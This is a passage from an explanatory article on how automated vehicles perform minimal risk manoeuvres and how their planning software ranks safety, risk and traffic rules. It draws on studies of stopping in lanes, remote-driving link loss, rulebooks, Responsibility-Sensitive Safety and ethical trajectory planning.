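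ISO 23793-1 does not cover how the ADS detects a failure or decides to begin the manoeuvre. ISO explains that too many different cases can lead to a manoeuvre, and that the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. A vehicle could therefore pass every stopping test in the standard but fail to detect on the road that it should stop.

### When stopping in the lane is right

Five years earlier, an industry group, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, had tried to specify when each kind of stop is appropriate. In its *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), the preferred outcome is "park vehicle", which means leaving the active lanes before stopping. The alternative, "stop-in-path", is a controlled stop in the vehicle's present lane or path. The consortium listed conditions in which stopping in the path is better or is the only option.

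| Condition | Example | Why the vehicle does not park |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, heavy traffic | The main power supply fails in a traffic jam | Reserve power may run out before the vehicle reaches the roadside |
| Severe mechanical fault | A broken axle, or steering that does not carry out a command | The vehicle cannot control its path for long enough |
| Large conflict between sensors | Several redundant sensors give contradictory data | The ADS cannot tell which data to trust |
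| Incapacitated ADS | An insect swarm covers several sensors, backup power fails, or a cyberattack has no known countermeasure | A stop is better than letting the vehicle roll on until it hits something |
| Crash damage | The vehicle has been in a collision | It can no longer move out of traffic |
| Extreme weather or a blocked road | A white-out, a sinkhole, or a fallen tree with no usable shoulder | There is no safe path to a parking place |

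If the ADS is incapacitated, a separate, cruder vehicle function stops the car. SAE calls this function a failure mitigation strategy, and the stop does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre. The consortium therefore wanted every vehicle to keep enough sensing, control and power in reserve for a controlled stop at any moment, even from 120 km/h, and to stay stationary afterwards without electrical power.

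Some of the list is debatable. Waiting in the path until somebody clears the obstruction is good advice for a fallen tree, but less so for a flooded road, where the water may still be rising. Deciding when to give up on parking is harder. A vehicle with failing power that spends 30 seconds looking for a parking place may not find one, and may then lack the power for a controlled stop. The consortium asked standards bodies to develop criteria for this decision. ISO's 2024 principles list the factors to consider but leave the trade-off to the developer.

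### Whether to try for the shoulder

A report for the German Federal Highway Research Institute shows how an engineer might calculate that trade-off. In *Risikobewertung unterschiedlicher Umsetzungsszenarien des Überführens eines automatisch gesteuerten Fahrzeugs*, Meyna, Heinrich and colleagues define the minimal risk state as a standstill in a safe place. The simpler version of their definition covers only whether the vehicle reaches such a place. The fuller version adds time, because the chance of getting there depends on how well the vehicle still functions and for how long.

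Meyna and colleagues divide the loss of function into four hazard classes, from low to very great. If the loss is great or very great, the vehicle must stop in its own lane. If it is low or moderate, the vehicle can cross a motorway to the hard shoulder, one lane at a time. They model each lane change as a separate module of yes-or-no conditions about the flow of traffic, whether the move is feasible, whether anything unexpected happens, and the decision to go, and attach probabilities to these conditions. They regard this as proof that a lane change can in principle be quantified, but recommend further research before anyone relies on the numbers.

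Invented numbers show what such a model could contribute. Let $P$ be the probability that the vehicle completes every lane change, and let $R_s$, $R_m$ and $R_l$ be the expected harm of stopping on the shoulder, getting stuck partway across, and stopping at once in the present lane. Trying for the shoulder is worthwhile when

$$P\,R_s+(1-P)\,R_m<R_l$$

Say that the harm is 1 if the vehicle completes the crossing, 300 if it tries and fails, and 100 if it stays where it is, and that it has two lanes to cross. With a 90 per cent chance of completing each lane change, $P$ is 0.81 and the attempt has an expected harm of about 58, so the vehicle should try. With an 80 per cent chance, $P$ drops to 0.64 and the expected harm rises to about 109, so it should stay where it is. Because a modest loss of reliability changes the decision, the example supports the institute's simple rule for badly damaged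 vehicles. A damaged vehicle would also have to estimate its own damage quite accurately.

A vehicle may have to repeat the feasibility check several times before a gap appears, and meanwhile the fault may get worse. Meyna and colleagues call this delay a dilemma. They also note that there is no agreed classification of functional loss in road vehicles and its effects on people in and around the vehicle, and point to aerospace for comparison.

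Clemens Arzt and Simone Ruth-Schumacher, the two lawyers who wrote the legal part of the report, concluded that stopping in a lane normally creates more danger than stopping on the shoulder, but that in both cases the danger usually ends only when somebody has properly secured the scene. An empty robotaxi cannot put out a warning triangle as a driver can, so how long it stands there matters as well as where it stops.

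### Ranking the places to stop

Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue that developers need a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because vehicles can lose different abilities and no single end state suits every case. Bryant Walker Smith says in a 2022 post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that he had proposed a hierarchy of conditions years earlier. According to Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, Gyllenhammar's group ranks the conditions by how restrictive they are. The group judges whether a condition is acceptable by how often vehicles end up in it, how risky the position is, and how quickly somebody can resolve it.

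One simple way of combining these factors is to multiply them. If vehicles reach condition $k$ on average $f_k$ times per hour of driving, face a crash risk of $h_k$ for each minute they stand there, and wait $T_k$ minutes for help, then the condition contributes

$$f_k\,h_k\,T_k$$

crashes per hour of driving. Suppose the risk is one in 10,000 per minute in a live lane and one in 100,000 per minute on the shoulder. A vehicle that gets help after three minutes in the lane has run a total risk of three in 10,000, while one that waits an hour on the shoulder has run a risk of six in 10,000. The shoulder is still the better place to stop if the wait is the same. But a company that wants to reduce risk may gain as much from hiring more remote staff as from improving its manoeuvres.

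The calculation also depends on how many vehicles need help at once. Waits that are usually short can become very long when a whole fleet stops together, as happened in San Francisco and Wuhan.

A ranking based on crash risk alone leaves out other harms. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of automated vehicles whose stops blocked traffic, emergency services or passengers' access. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several vehicles pulled over as their developers intended, which reduced their own risk of a crash, but some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Tandon and colleagues argue that the usual approach assumes that a vehicle which moves less is safer and that the surrounding traffic will adapt. They chose incidents in which stopping had gone wrong, so the collection cannot show how often this happens. The incidents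 do show that a developer who wants to minimise the total harm $R(a)$ has to include people who are nowhere near the vehicle, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. The UN's proposed guidance on end states does not settle how much weight to give them.

### Braking with a driver close behind

A sudden stop most directly endangers the people in the vehicle behind. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) examined this risk for remote driving, where, unlike in remote assistance, a person elsewhere steers and brakes the vehicle over a radio link. If the link fails, the vehicle may have no ADS to take over, so many developers make it brake to a standstill immediately.

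The study used drone recordings of traffic on a straight city road with a 50 km/h limit. The researchers selected cars and vans that were following another vehicle and excluded cases with pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Each of the remaining video frames, about 186,000 in all, became the start of a simulation. The front vehicle lost its connection and immediately braked at either 3.41 m/s² or about half that rate. The driver behind reacted after a fixed delay.

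The researchers modelled that driver in two ways. In the simpler model, the driver brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s² after the delay. The other, the intelligent driver model, comes from traffic-flow research and adjusts the braking to the two vehicles' speeds and the gap between them. The table gives the percentage of starting scenes that ended in a collision.

| Reaction time | Firm braking, simple model | Firm braking, intelligent driver model | Gentle braking, simple model | Gentle braking, intelligent driver model |
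|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 s | 8.06 | 8.74 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 1.5 s | 27.44 | 46.65 | 6.24 | 7.19 |
| 2.0 s | 49.04 | 73.09 | 19.12 | 34.96 |
| 2.5 s | 65.13 | 86.09 | 37.44 | 82.63 |

The longer reaction times are realistic. Brettin and Braun's group cite research in which the overwhelming majority of drivers react within 2 seconds, and an American road-design standard that assumes 2.5 seconds.

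The rates climb so steeply because many drivers in city traffic leave a gap of more than 7 metres but less than 28. If both vehicles travel at 50 km/h and brake equally hard, the driver behind needs a gap equal to the distance covered before reacting, which is about 28 metres for a reaction time of 2 seconds. If the front vehicle brakes half as hard and the driver behind brakes firmly, about 7 metres is enough.

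The firm braking in this study is within the EU's target of no more than 4 m/s² for minimal risk manoeuvres. An ADS that follows the EU rule can therefore still surprise the driver behind. Unlike the remotely driven vehicle in the simulation, however, it can detect that somebody is following closely and brake more gently. The EU's figure seems better understood as an upper limit than as a safe rate in all traffic.

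The researchers make clear that the percentages are not crash rates. They did not model how often connections fail or how often a remotely driven vehicle has another close behind it. Successive video frames of the same two vehicles also count as separate scenes. Even with a reaction time of zero, 63 scenes ended in a collision, all involving the same pair of vehicles. The recordings cover one stretch of road, neither vehicle could swerve, and the intelligent driver model was built to simulate traffic flow, not rear-end crashes. When the researchers let both vehicles brake much harder, at 6.5 m/s², with a reaction time of 1 second, about 10 per cent of scenes still ended in a collision. The study supports the researchers' modest claim that such collisions are plausible in everyday traffic and that developers must include them in their risk analysis.

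The researchers based severity on engineering guidance rather than simulating injuries. Under that guidance, a rear impact can injure people above a threshold of between 4 and 10 km/h. In this scenario the impact could reach 50 km/h. A lorry behind would make it worse, because when vehicles of very different mass collide, the people in the lighter one are much more likely to die. Even if the remotely driven vehicle is empty, the collision may injure the lorry driver or push the vehicle onto the pavement. The researchers also point out that human drivers rarely brake this hard without a visible reason. These collisions would therefore add to the existing ones.

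Gentler braking makes a vehicle without guidance travel further, so it may leave its lane or hit something ahead. One proposal is for the remote driver to always keep a clear corridor ahead of the vehicle, long enough for it to stop in. The vehicle has to drive slowly if the corridor is long and brake hard if it is short. A pedestrian may also step into the corridor after the link has failed.

How hard the vehicle brakes therefore affects how risk is divided between people ahead and people behind, as well as between occupants and everyone else. Hard braking protects a pedestrian ahead but puts the people in the car behind at more risk than gentle braking would. Prioritising occupants does not clearly determine how hard to brake, because they can be hurt in a collision from either direction.

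### Leaving the stop

Most regulations and standards cover the vehicle only until it has stopped. The EU requires it to stay there until self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes its trip. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules on how the vehicle should rejoin traffic, and no rules for a vehicle whose fault nobody can clear on the spot. Their paper concerns privately owned cars on public roads, where a remote operator must decide what happens next.

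Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre. Most are failures and disturbances within the operational design domain (ODD), such as a broken sensor, a lost radio link or flash ice, and a few occur at the limits of the ODD. They also added a group of their own for events that the designers had not expected or considered. It includes foreseeable hazards that nobody foresaw, foreseeable hazards that are more extreme than planned, combinations of events that nobody could have imagined, and passengers who behave wrongly. The cause matters after the stop because it affects whether the operator can confirm that the problem is over. The operator can see that heavy rain has ended, but it is not obvious what to check if the car stopped because the automated driving system was confused by something it had never met.

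For five of the reasons, Kröger and Brettin drew scenario trees in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts. Each tree starts with an event, such as a failure of the internal power supply, and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches an end state. In most branches the vehicle began its manoeuvre safely and came to a proper stop. But in some it would have kept driving in breach of the traffic rules or in conditions it was not designed for, because nothing triggered a fallback. Kröger and Brettin therefore ask whether somebody outside the vehicle needs to monitor it continuously, which would be expensive and remove one of the main economic advantages of driverless vehicles.

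Many branches ended with the vehicle temporarily returning to traffic to reach a better place, sometimes with part of the ADS still defective. Deciding whether to move the vehicle is hardest on a motorway. If a car has stopped in a live lane, the operator has a strong reason to move it to the shoulder. But the connection might fail during the move, the damaged car might swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to set off. Moving a car that is already on the shoulder is less urgent, and the operator may reasonably leave it there even if it works, because rejoining fast traffic is riskier than waiting. On city streets, traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stopped cars, so the operator usually has more time.

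The trees have no probabilities, so they show what can happen but not how often. They do show a case that none of the three priorities resolves, in which both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk. Under risk minimisation, the vehicle takes the smaller risk, but that risk is still unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin suggest preventing the case in advance. If a vehicle could not stop at an acceptable risk on some stretch of road, its developers should remove that stretch from the ODD, even if the vehicle can drive there without difficulty. Alternatively, the vehicle could continue with reduced function to a better place before it stops.

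Kröger and Brettin also doubt that a remote operator can always make the right decision. The operator may be supervising several vehicles and may have had nothing to do for hours. When a vehicle stops, the operator must quickly understand the situation from sensors that may be faulty. Kröger and Brettin find it paradoxical that engineers who automated driving to remove human error now rely on a human to handle the system's hardest failures. They think a better ADS could do much of this work, including running a health check and planning how to leave the stop, but they expect outside help to remain necessary while these cars are being introduced.

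### Limiting where people may drive remotely

Developers often describe remote operation as a way of taking a vehicle where its ADS cannot go. Brettin and Salem's group use roadworks as their example. The ADS reaches the site, which is outside its ODD, and calls a remote operator, who guides the vehicle through and hands control back at the far end. If the connection fails halfway, the ADS is supposed to bring the vehicle to a safe stop in a place its developers did not design it for. It might hit a worker or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

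One proposal would allow people to control a vehicle remotely only where it can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection. Remote operation would then have its own operational design domain (ODD), which could be larger than that of the automated driving system (ADS) because the vehicle could carry a dedicated system whose only task is to stop it safely. For example, finding a safe place to stop among traffic cones is easier than driving through them. The proposal departs from ISO 23793-1, which treats the manoeuvre as a function of the ADS and not of a separate system.

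The main benefit is that safety would no longer depend on a perfect radio link, which no developer can guarantee because it relies on masts and network traffic outside the developer's control. In its guidance on remotely operated vehicles, BSI already asks for enough onboard automation to make a safe stop when the link fails, and cautions that a straight-line stop will often be risky.

The proposal would limit where remote operators can take a vehicle. It allows for possible exceptions in emergencies, natural disasters and war zones, where driving without a reliable fallback may still prevent greater harm. It would also require companies to build and test an additional system. One of the four authors works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving. If anything, this makes the proposal more credible, because it would restrict his employer's business.

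Leon Brettin co-wrote this proposal, the connection-loss study and the paper on leaving the stop, so the three do not independently confirm that stopping can be unsafe. However, the arithmetic of following distances does not depend on the author, and BSI reached a similar view of straight-line stops.

The proposal works best for situations that developers can describe in advance, such as roadworks. They can test whether the dedicated system stops safely among cones and barriers, and include or exclude roadworks accordingly. They have no test results for an event that nobody foresaw, and the vehicle and the operator may both be unable to determine whether a safe stop is available. The operator then has to decide whether the vehicle should move, and the vehicle needs a stopping plan that stays valid even if the operator is wrong. Some planning software is designed to provide one by verifying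 a safe stopping path before each new movement.

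## How planning software ranks safety, risk and traffic rules

The planner is the part of an ADS that computes where the vehicle will go over the next few seconds. In a common design, it generates hundreds of candidate trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point, and scores them. The vehicle follows the best candidate for a fraction of a second before the planner starts again with new sensor data. Developers set priorities by choosing how the planner scores candidates and what criteria it uses to discard them.

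Designers cannot practically write a response for every emergency because the number of cases grows too fast as hazards combine. *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (Gleirscher, 2017) models only ten hazards, including a sensor fault, low fuel and an inattentive driver, but their combinations produce 7,128 states. A rule that scores candidate manoeuvres also covers cases nobody listed, but how well it chooses depends on how accurately the planner estimates each manoeuvre's outcome.

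### Four ways to encode an order

Give each candidate $a$ several costs $c_1(a), c_2(a),\dots$, such as the expected injuries to occupants, the expected injuries to everyone else, and the number of traffic rules it breaks. The simplest method adds them up with weights:

$$\min_a \sum_j w_j\,c_j(a)$$

A planner that uses a weighted sum can always choose an option, even when every candidate breaks a rule, because it only has to find the best score. The drawback is that a large enough gain on one factor can outweigh a loss on another. If the score includes journey time, the planner will accept a small danger to avoid a long enough delay.

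Hard constraints prevent such trades. The planner minimises one cost and discards every candidate that exceeds a limit on any of the others:

$$\min_a c_0(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_j(a)\le\alpha_j\ \text{ for every } j$$

If no candidate stays within all the limits, the planner returns no plan just when the vehicle most needs one. Tong, Guo and colleagues use this form in *Risk Monitoring and Mitigation for Automated Vehicles* for a supervisor that changes the normal planner's commands as little as possible while bringing the risk below a limit by a deadline. In one example, a car loses its only camera at 25 m/s and has four to six seconds to slow almost to a standstill. Its brakes can do that in about 2.7 seconds, so no command would meet a two-second deadline.

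In another of their simulations, the car's vision system kept losing track of a stationary truck. Adding the supervisor raised the share of avoided collisions from 0 to 47 per cent, but the car still hit the truck in more than half the runs. The supervisor also treats a full stop as the safe state, without accounting for drivers behind the car.

When no plan satisfies every constraint, engineers often let the planner exceed a limit with a large penalty, known as a slack penalty. This guarantees an answer but brings back the weighted sum, so engineers must again choose how large to make the penalty. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) arranges the slacks in tiers by priority.

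Lexical ordering needs no prices. The planner keeps the candidates with the lowest value of the most important cost, then compares only those on the next cost, and so on:

$$A_1=\arg\min_{a\in A}c_1(a),\qquad A_2=\arg\min_{a\in A_1}c_2(a),\qquad\dots$$

If every candidate breaks the top rule, the planner keeps the ones that break it least. But lower-ranked rules matter only in a tie, and estimated risks almost never tie exactly. A difference of one in a billion on the top rule would override everything below it. Developers can avoid this by treating small differences as ties, but then they have to decide what counts as small.

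All three methods require the developer to settle how every pair of objectives compares. A rulebook does not. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed the idea at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. Each rule $r$ gives a trajectory a number for how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. The developer may rank one rule above another, give them equal rank, or leave them unranked. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if

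$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y),\ \text{ there is a higher-ranked } r' \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y)$$

This means that wherever $x$ does worse on one rule, it must do better on a more important one. A complete ranking of the rules gives lexical ordering. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) adds that the usual weighted sum corresponds to ranking all the rules equally, so the rulebook covers both methods and the partial rankings in between.

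nuTonomy used minimum-violation planning to drive with a rulebook, searching for the trajectory that breaks the rules least, in order of priority. Censi and colleagues treat no plan as infeasible, because sometimes every outcome is terrible and the car must still pick the least terrible one. This works only if each rule measures how badly it is broken. Under a speed rule that scores 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it, a car that has to exceed the limit has no reason to exceed it only slightly. A better rule multiplies the time spent above the limit by the size of the excess. For unavoidable collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car brakes as hard as it can even when it cannot stop in time.

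A rulebook with unranked rules may leave the planner with several trajectories, none better or worse than the others. The planner can pick any of them. This is harmless if they differ only in comfort, but if they differ in who gets hurt, the developer has left a moral choice to chance or to the order in which the software lists the options.

### A fallen load beside a solid line

Suppose a car is driving on the left side of the road, and a load that has fallen from a lorry blocks its lane. To its right is a solid centre line, and to its left is a grass verge where people sometimes walk. The car can wait, cross the line, or mount the verge. In this example, both ways round the load are illegal. The following invented numbers give the expected serious injuries per million such events.

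| Manoeuvre | Occupants | Others | Total | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the lane | 8 | 4 | 12 | Yes |
| Cross the line | 3 | 6 | 9 | No |
| Mount the verge | 2 | 12 | 14 | No |

Under legal priority, the car waits because that is the only lawful option. Under risk minimisation, it crosses the line because that option has the lowest injury total. Under occupant priority, it mounts the verge because 2 occupant injuries are fewer than 3, and the six extra injuries to other people are not counted.

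If the software adds a penalty $w$ to the total risk for each violation, waiting scores 12, crossing scores $9+w$, and mounting the verge scores $14+w$. The car crosses if $w$ is below 3 and waits if it is above 3. At 3 the two options tie, because one broken rule then counts as much as three serious injuries per million events. Someone at the company has to choose $w$, and two cars that behave differently at this load may run software that differs only in that number.

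A penalty of 10 would make the car obey the law here, but it would not make the law take priority in every case. If a lorry were approaching from behind and the occupants' risk from waiting rose from 8 to 80, the total for waiting would be 84, and the car would cross unless $w$ was above 75. A weighted sum can reproduce strict obedience only up to the level of danger its weights allow for, and danger is most likely to exceed that level in unanticipated situations.

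Using weights also shows how extreme strict occupant priority is. If each injury to an occupant counts $k$ times as much as an injury to someone else, and illegality carries no penalty, the car crosses the line for any $k$ between 0.4 and 6. It mounts the verge only if $k$ is above 6. A manufacturer could therefore favour its customers quite strongly without changing the manoeuvre that equal weighting produces.

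Hard constraints can rule out every option. If the developer bans illegal manoeuvres and also caps the occupants' risk at 5, the ban rules out crossing and using the verge, and the cap rules out waiting. A rulebook that ranks both kinds of injury above the law, but not against each other, rules out none of these options. If the developer ranks the two kinds of injury equally and adds them up, the car crosses.

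The ranking matters less if the numbers change slightly. If a bend hides part of the oncoming lane, for example, crossing might carry a risk to others of 10 instead of 6, raising its total to 13. The car would then wait under either risk minimisation or legal priority, whatever the value of $w$. Crossing and waiting tie when the risk to others is 9. Few planners could distinguish 6 in a million from 9 in a million for an event they have never encountered, so in a case like this the vehicle's behaviour depends as much on estimation error as on the ethical ranking.

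### What happens when fault ranks first

Censi and colleagues tried several rulebooks on nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. In one experiment they simulated two vehicles appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a collision.

The automated car faced a vehicle driving the wrong way in its lane. With a single rule against collisions, scored by impact speed, the planned trajectory swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the swerve gave the car more distance to slow down. The researchers then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault priority over avoiding those caused by somebody else. The car now stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

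Avoiding fault is a different priority from protecting occupants, minimising total risk or obeying the law, although it is close to obeying the law. It would help protect a company legally, but accepting a more severe crash to avoid blame seems hard to defend. D'Amato and colleagues gave a better justification for the same manoeuvre, arguing that a vehicle may not draw a bystander into its own emergency. The trajectory alone would not show which reason the developer had in mind.

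The company's production rulebook had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and regarded every other ranking as open to discussion. They wanted regulators, not engineers, to set the priorities on safety and liability after a public debate.

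Later work uses similar rankings. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts collision avoidance first, then a rule against dangerous overtaking, then one that mainly affects the flow of traffic. It also identifies a problem that no ranking can solve: a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead may obey every rule until it nears a traffic sign, then find no lawful trajectory that the car can physically follow. Looking further ahead prevents many such violations, but the planner still cannot foresee a sudden event such as a falling load. The car is then more likely to have to break a rule, and the ranking determines which one.

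*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines a strict ranking with rules written in a formal language that engineers also use for traffic law. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing planners against several objectives, sorts rules into groups that users can reorder. For an ambulance on duty, progress can rank above keeping to the correct side of the road. Its algorithm can also swap groups repeatedly to match people's judgements about which trajectories are better. The ranking then depends on which people the developer asks and which scenes they see, and few of those scenes will resemble an unforeseen event.

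### Keeping a verified stop ready

Ranking helps the planner choose among bad options. Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff developed fail-safe planning to ensure that the planner always has at least one good option, a stopping trajectory that the software has already checked.

In each cycle, an ordinary planner proposes the vehicle's next short movement. A separate module then computes the set $O(t)$ of all the places that other road users could occupy at each future time $t$. It does not predict what they will probably do. It includes everything they could physically do while obeying the traffic rules, such as braking hard, speeding up to the limit or changing lanes. The software next looks for a way to stop that begins where the proposed movement ends. If $V(t)$ is the area the vehicle would cover during that stop, the stop passes when

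$$V(t)\cap O(t)=\varnothing\quad\text{at every } t \text{ until the vehicle stands still}$$

If the software finds such a stop, the vehicle makes the proposed movement and stores the stop for later. If it doesn't, the vehicle carries out the stop it verified in the previous cycle. A vehicle that starts with one verified stop therefore provably always has one, so the hard constraint on safety can never leave it without a plan.

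The proof holds only if the sensors detect every relevant object, with position errors inside a known range, and the vehicle brakes and steers as its mathematical model predicts. Other road users must also stay within the set $O(t)$, and the place where the vehicle stops must remain safe. Researchers call the result legal safety, because the vehicle will not cause a crash as long as other people obey the law. If a driver breaks a rule, the software can drop the assumption that this driver will obey it and compute a larger set, but the stop it verified a moment earlier may already be unsafe.

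An unforeseen event can break any of these assumptions. If the system mistakes an overturned white trailer for open sky, the trailer never enters $O(t)$, and the software verifies a path straight through it. Spilled diesel can make the braking distance longer than the model allows. $O(t)$ also leaves out a car driving the wrong way down a motorway. A full stop may be safe almost everywhere but not in a tunnel filling with smoke.

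Legal safety also does not account for how many people get hurt. A driver who follows too closely is at fault for running into a car that brakes, but Brettin and Braun's group found that many city drivers follow that closely. A fail-safe stop could therefore lead to a crash that injures two people in the car behind, even though the automated vehicle is not legally at fault.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

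Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, took a related approach in 2017 with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wrote down what a careful driver owes to others as a small set of formulas. The best known gives the distance a car must keep from the one in front:

$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

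Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at $a$ during the response time and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$. If the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must respond by braking at $b_{\min}$ or harder. RSS has similar formulas for the distance to the side, and rules for right of way and places with a blocked view.

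There would be no collisions if everyone on the road followed the model. If only the automated car follows it, other people can still hit the car, but the car will never be to blame under the model's own definition. Censi and colleagues claim that their ranking of at-fault collisions above other collisions "fully captures" the concept. That seems right for allocating blame, but their example has no equivalent of the distance formula, and keeping that distance prevents most of the crashes.

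The guarantee can fail when braking differs from what the formula assumes. For two vehicles travelling at 50 km/h, with illustrative values of $\rho=0.5$ seconds, $a=2$ m/s², $b_{\min}=4$ m/s² and $b_{\max}=8$ m/s², the safe distance is about 23 metres. If the vehicle in front is a lorry and its load falls off and stops dead, rather than braking at 8 m/s², the formula must use $v_f=0$ for the load, which gives a safe distance of about 35 metres. A car following at the original safe distance would be 12 metres too close. Wet leaves that reduced the following car's braking to 3 m/s² would have a similar effect, because it would then need about 32 metres behind an ordinary car.

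Larger margins would cover more of these surprises, but if every car allowed for the vehicle ahead to stop instantly, traffic would have to spread out or slow down a great deal, and other drivers would cut into the gaps. Choosing values for $\rho$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ therefore means judging how much mobility to give up for safety.

### Dividing the risk

RSS and fail-safe planning do not weigh one person's injury against another's. A planner developed at the Technical University of Munich does so explicitly, as described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022). For each candidate trajectory, it estimates the probability of hitting each road user, using a neural network that predicts how the others will move. It then multiplies this probability by the harm $H$ of the collision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

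The harm estimate starts from the sudden change in speed that each party suffers. For party $A$ in a collision with $B$ it is equivalent to

$$\Delta v_A=\frac{u}{1+m_A/m_B}$$

where $m$ is mass and $u$ is the speed of the two parties relative to each other, which depends on how fast each is moving and the angle at which they meet. When a 1.5-tonne car collides with a 15-tonne truck, the car's speed changes ten times as much as the truck's. The team converts $\Delta v$ into a probability of serious injury with curves fitted to American crash data, using separate curves for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The model leaves out age, sex and property damage.

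If $R_i$ is the resulting risk to person $i$ and $n$ is the number of people, the planner combines three costs:

$$J_B=\frac1n\sum_i R_i,\qquad J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i-R_j|,\qquad J_M=\Big(\max_i H_i\Big)^{\gamma}$$

The "Bayes" cost $J_B$ is the average risk, so minimising it is risk minimisation. The equality cost $J_E$ grows when risks are uneven. The maximin cost $J_M$ depends on the worst harm that could happen to anyone, however improbable, with a factor $\gamma\ge1$ to moderate it. This is more extreme than the maximin rule that compares people's expected harms.

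The planner subtracts a fourth term, $J_R=\sum_i r_iR_i$, from the Bayes cost to reduce the weight of people who are responsible for the danger, such as a driver who has broken a traffic rule. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the algorithm will never try to increase such a person's risk without any benefit, but the formulas as printed don't quite ensure this. $J_B$ is divided by the number of people, $n$, but $J_R$ is not, so with four people present, anyone whose responsibility $r_i$ exceeds a quarter has a negative weight in these two terms. Dividing $J_R$ by $n$ too would fix this. The simulations left responsibility out, so the problem does not affect their results.

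The planner first sorts trajectories into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk. It then uses this weighted sum to choose among the trajectories in the best level that contains any. If no trajectory is fully valid, it ignores comfort and travel time and considers only risk. This sets a firm risk limit in ordinary driving while still letting the planner choose a trajectory in an emergency.

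Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), shows the effect of the risk limit on a country road with a slow scooter ahead and heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the vehicle overtook because the growing delay outweighed the danger, but with a limit of one in ten million it stayed behind the scooter. The planner had to look at least two seconds ahead to make this choice, because overtaking did not appear dangerous within a one-second horizon.

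He also ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous, under six settings. The table shows the total harm from all collisions in each setting. The figures for other road users already include vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

| Setting | Automated vehicle | All other road users | Vulnerable road users only | Total |
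|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Mixed, with weights from a survey | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No explicit risk cost | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The selfish setting, which minimises only the automated vehicle's own risk, is close to occupant priority. Compared with the Bayes setting, it reduced harm to the automated vehicle by about 4 per cent but more than doubled harm to vulnerable road users. That small gain doesn't justify the added harm, even if a company may favour its passengers somewhat. The selfish setting still caused less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the planner with no risk cost, because most collisions harm both sides and avoiding them protects others too.

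Compared with the selfish setting, the mixed setting, which Geisslinger calls the ethical algorithm, reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 1.91. It increased harm to the automated vehicle by 0.51 and harm to people in other vehicles by 1.07, a figure derived by subtraction from the table. Most of the extra harm therefore fell on people in other vehicles rather than on the automated vehicle's occupants.

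The maximin principle did badly for every group, including the people it should protect, probably because it responds to the worst imaginable collision and gives too little weight to the one about to happen. The equality principle led to the least harm for vulnerable road users but a high level of harm for the automated vehicle.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Collisions were rare, other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the vehicle, and the vehicle's own harm includes crashes into static objects and the road edge. Total harm halved once the planner considered risk sensibly, and that result is much more convincing than the 0.33 gap between the mixed and selfish settings. The earlier paper by Geisslinger and colleagues, which weighted the principles equally, also found that the fair planner shifted risk from vulnerable road users to the vehicle. However,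 accident harm to other road users as a whole was similar under the fair and selfish planners.

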